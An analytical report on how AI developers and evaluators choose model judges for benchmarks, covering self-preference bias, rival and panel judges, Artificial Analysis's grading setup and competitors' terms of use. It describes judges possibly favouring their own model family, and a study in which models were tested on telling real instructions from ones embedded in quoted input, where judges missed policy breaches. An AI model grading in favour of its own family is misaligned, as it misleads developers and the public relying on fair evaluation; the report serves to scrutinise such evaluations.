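For Parametric, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as sole judge with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The rankings and trends stayed the same, so the team kept the single judge because it was simpler to maintain. This is a useful check, but not a fully independent one, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also supplied a third of the panel's grades. The Parametric judge also compares each answer with a short reference answer, which leaves little room for favouritism.

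Even a small bias toward Gemini models could affect a close ranking. Gemini 3 Pro led overall with 68.8, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in second with 62.1 and GPT-5 in third with 61.8. If Google's judges gave Gemini models an extra half point on Parametric, on Search and in their half of the Grounding score, those models' overall scores would rise by about 0.3 points, which is as large as the gap between second and third place. Nothing in the paper suggests that such a bonus exists, and the margins of error are larger than the gap.

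Google also influenced the questions. For Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using web search, and the team kept a question only if a Wikipedia page that Gemini had found supported its answer. The team then removed any question that at least one of five open models could answer. It chose open models so that this filter wouldn't depend on the proprietary models in the ranking. Three people checked each remaining question, and they could correct a wrong answer instead of discarding the question. On Search, the filtering worked against Google, because the team dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Kaggle, which Google owns, runs all the evaluations, and part of each question set is private.

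### Asking a rival's model to grade

A developer can answer suspicions about its own judge by having a competitor's model regrade the same outputs. Anthropic did this in November 2025 with a test of whether chatbots treat opposing political views equally. *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes the test, which covers six models and thousands of prompts. A Claude model reads a chatbot's replies to a pair of requests from opposite political sides and decides whether the chatbot treated both sides even-handedly.

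Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives the scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In these results, which Anthropic published, two rivals' models scored slightly higher than its own, but OpenAI's and Meta's scored well below them.

As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic reports in the notes published with the code that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The two companies' models may be more consistent than people, or they may share preferences that people don't.

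The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders were measuring somewhat different things, and Meta, which makes Llama 4 but had no judge in the test, had the most at stake in which grader was right.

GPT-5 also used Anthropic's grading instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to meet its own definition of even-handedness, then tests every company's models against that definition. A competitor's judge can show whether Claude applies the instructions fairly, but not whether the instructions suit Claude better than other models.

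Using a rival's model as the judge is attractive because any bias towards the judge's own family should count against the sponsor. If GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models and Claude still beats them, the result is more convincing than the same result from a Claude judge. This works well with two contestants but less well with more. Suppose the sponsor's model deserves 80 points, a third company's 79 and the model from the judge's developer 78. A two-point bonus from the judge puts its developer level with the sponsor and ahead of the third company, which had no say in choosing the judge.

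The sponsor can also choose which competitor's judge to use. If it tries judges from three competitors and reports only the most favourable one, the check will look independent to readers even though the sponsor selected the judge. Judges also do not always favour models from their own family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own answers to everyday questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and a judge may favour a competitor's model trained on its outputs.

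Letting each developer's judge grade only other developers' models doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose there are three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the Claude judge is six points stricter than the others toward every model. Google's and OpenAI's models would get half their grades from Claude, so their average scores would drop by three points, while Claude models would lose nothing because Claude never grades them. The evaluator would have to correct for each judge's strictness before comparing the scores.

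In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Such an exchange gives both companies a reason to be careful, since each can respond to the other's criticism, but it could also tempt them to go easy on each other.

### An outside ranking with the contestants' judges

Artificial Analysis ranks other companies' models, so it has no entry of its own to favour, but it uses models from some of those companies as judges. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how it grades each of the nine tests that are combined into one score in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index.

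| Share of the index | Grader | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | One OpenAI judge | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf |
| 15% | Software tests and one OpenAI judge | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| 15% | Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | AA-Briefcase |
| 30% | Code | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench-AA |
| 10% | The benchmark's official grading server | CritPt v2 |

An OpenAI model is therefore the only judge for tests that make up 45% of the index. The room for favouritism varies by test. On AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, it applies a rubric and isn't told which model wrote the answer. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its judge, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores and Surge AI's aren't directly comparable.

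AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, uses judges from three developers, with the stated aim of reducing bias towards a judge's own model or family. A single judge decides each verdict, and Artificial Analysis balances how often each judge is used. If every judge gave its own developer's models a bonus of three points, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each gain one point on average, while models from DeepSeek or Moonshot would gain nothing. The bias would cancel out among the three companies that supply judges, but they would still have an advantage over other developers.

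Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, its own version of OpenAI's professional tasks. At first the only judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its judgments put two rivals' models at the top, with GPT-5.2 first and Claude Opus 4.5 second, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. *Artificial Analysis*, a set of notes on an interview about the company, reports second-hand that extensive testing had found no self-preference in the judge. The company still replaced the single judge with a panel of three in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Tasks with audio or video still have a single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it can process those files directly.

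A single judge can also have a veto when a panel does the rest of the scoring. In Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark, three judges apply the rubric, and GPT-6 Sol separately checks for claims that the case documents don't support. One serious false claim reduces the task's score to zero, and the panel can't overrule the check. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol for this role after comparing alternatives.

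Sometimes the model that grades a benchmark is also one of its top scorers. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's harder medical benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside a product for doctors, compared with 43.7 for doctors' written responses. Artificial Analysis discloses the grader, so readers can at least see the overlap.

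LiveBench, a benchmark first released in 2024, avoids the need for a model judge by asking only questions with objective answers that code can check. This approach cannot assess most of what AA-Briefcase measures, such as the depth of an analysis or the look of a presentation.

### Two examples from research papers

Academic researchers usually have no competing product, but they face the same choices. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tested whether models can tell a real instruction from one that merely appears in their input, for example inside a quoted document. Three open models answered 18 prompts each. One of them, GLM-4.7 Flash, then judged all 54 outputs, including its own 18, and its input included the expected behaviour for each prompt. Reynolds disclosed both facts in the abstract.

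The judge recognised none of the 11 partial successes and called ten of them full successes. It also caught only three of the seven outputs that broke the stated policy. Reynolds then had two Mistral models, neither of them a contestant, judge the same outputs. Neither recognised more than two of the partial successes, so self-grading can't be the only cause of that failure. The larger Mistral model caught six of the seven policy breaches, but only three when it couldn't see the expected behaviour. Because the judges also differ in size and ability, the comparison can't isolate self-preference. Reynolds also wrote both the prompts and the labels, which makes the answer key less reliable.

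Reynolds also cites a 2026 study in which Alloula and colleagues gave judges altered definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but on average the judges changed only 5%. Even when an evaluator writes the rubric, the verdicts may therefore still partly reflect the idea of safety held by the company that developed the judge.

Hamdi and colleagues tested 15 models on writing engineering programs and scored them by using code to check whether each program's output matched a reference. They used model judges only to explain why AI agents had submitted wrong programs even after checking their own work. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each assigned causes to 249 failures. When they disagreed, GPT-6 Astra made the final decision without being told which model had written the program or which judge had assigned which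 cause.

The three judges fully agreed on the causes of only 104 failures, so an OpenAI model decided the causes of the other 145, or 58%. It was instructed not to follow the majority. Two of the six models whose failures it reviewed also came from OpenAI. Hiding the models' names makes favouritism harder but leaves each model's style visible. A biased adjudicator could distort only the reported causes, such as the finding that 73.1% of the failures involved inadequate test coverage, and could not turn a failure into a pass.

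### What a rival's terms allow

A company that wants to grade with a competitor's model also needs the competitor's permission. OpenAI's 2025 business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training a competing model.

A judge's verdicts are also output, so using a rival's verdicts as a training reward seems to fall under both restrictions. Grading finished models for a published comparison seems much safer. Using a rival's judge in routine development falls somewhere in between. If a company has the judge score ten versions of its new model and continues with the best one, the judge supplies no training data, but its verdicts help decide which version of a competing product is developed.

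In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over what it called a breach of its terms, but said it would keep providing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception allows OpenAI to run checks with Claude like those Anthropic has run with GPT-5. It also lets the supplier decide what counts as an evaluation, so a company whose models score badly under a rival's judge might be able to use that judge only as long as the rival agrees.

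### Standards for independent evaluators

Other industries regulate testers' conflicts of interest as well as the accuracy of their results. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including commercial and financial pressure, and to show how it removes or reduces them, even if all its test results are correct.

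An AI evaluator that followed the same principle would name the exact version of its judge, say who chose it and when, list the alternatives it tried, and settle on the judge before seeing the results. By that measure, Artificial Analysis's page does well at naming its judges. Cheng and colleagues do well at reporting the alternatives for Grounding but don't name the judge for Multimodal. OpenAI goes further in one respect in its GDPval disclosure, by reporting a weakness that concerns the company's own models.

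These documents record what evaluators chose and disclosed, but they can't show how much a different judge would have changed the scores. Measuring that would require people and judges from several developers to grade the same outputs.
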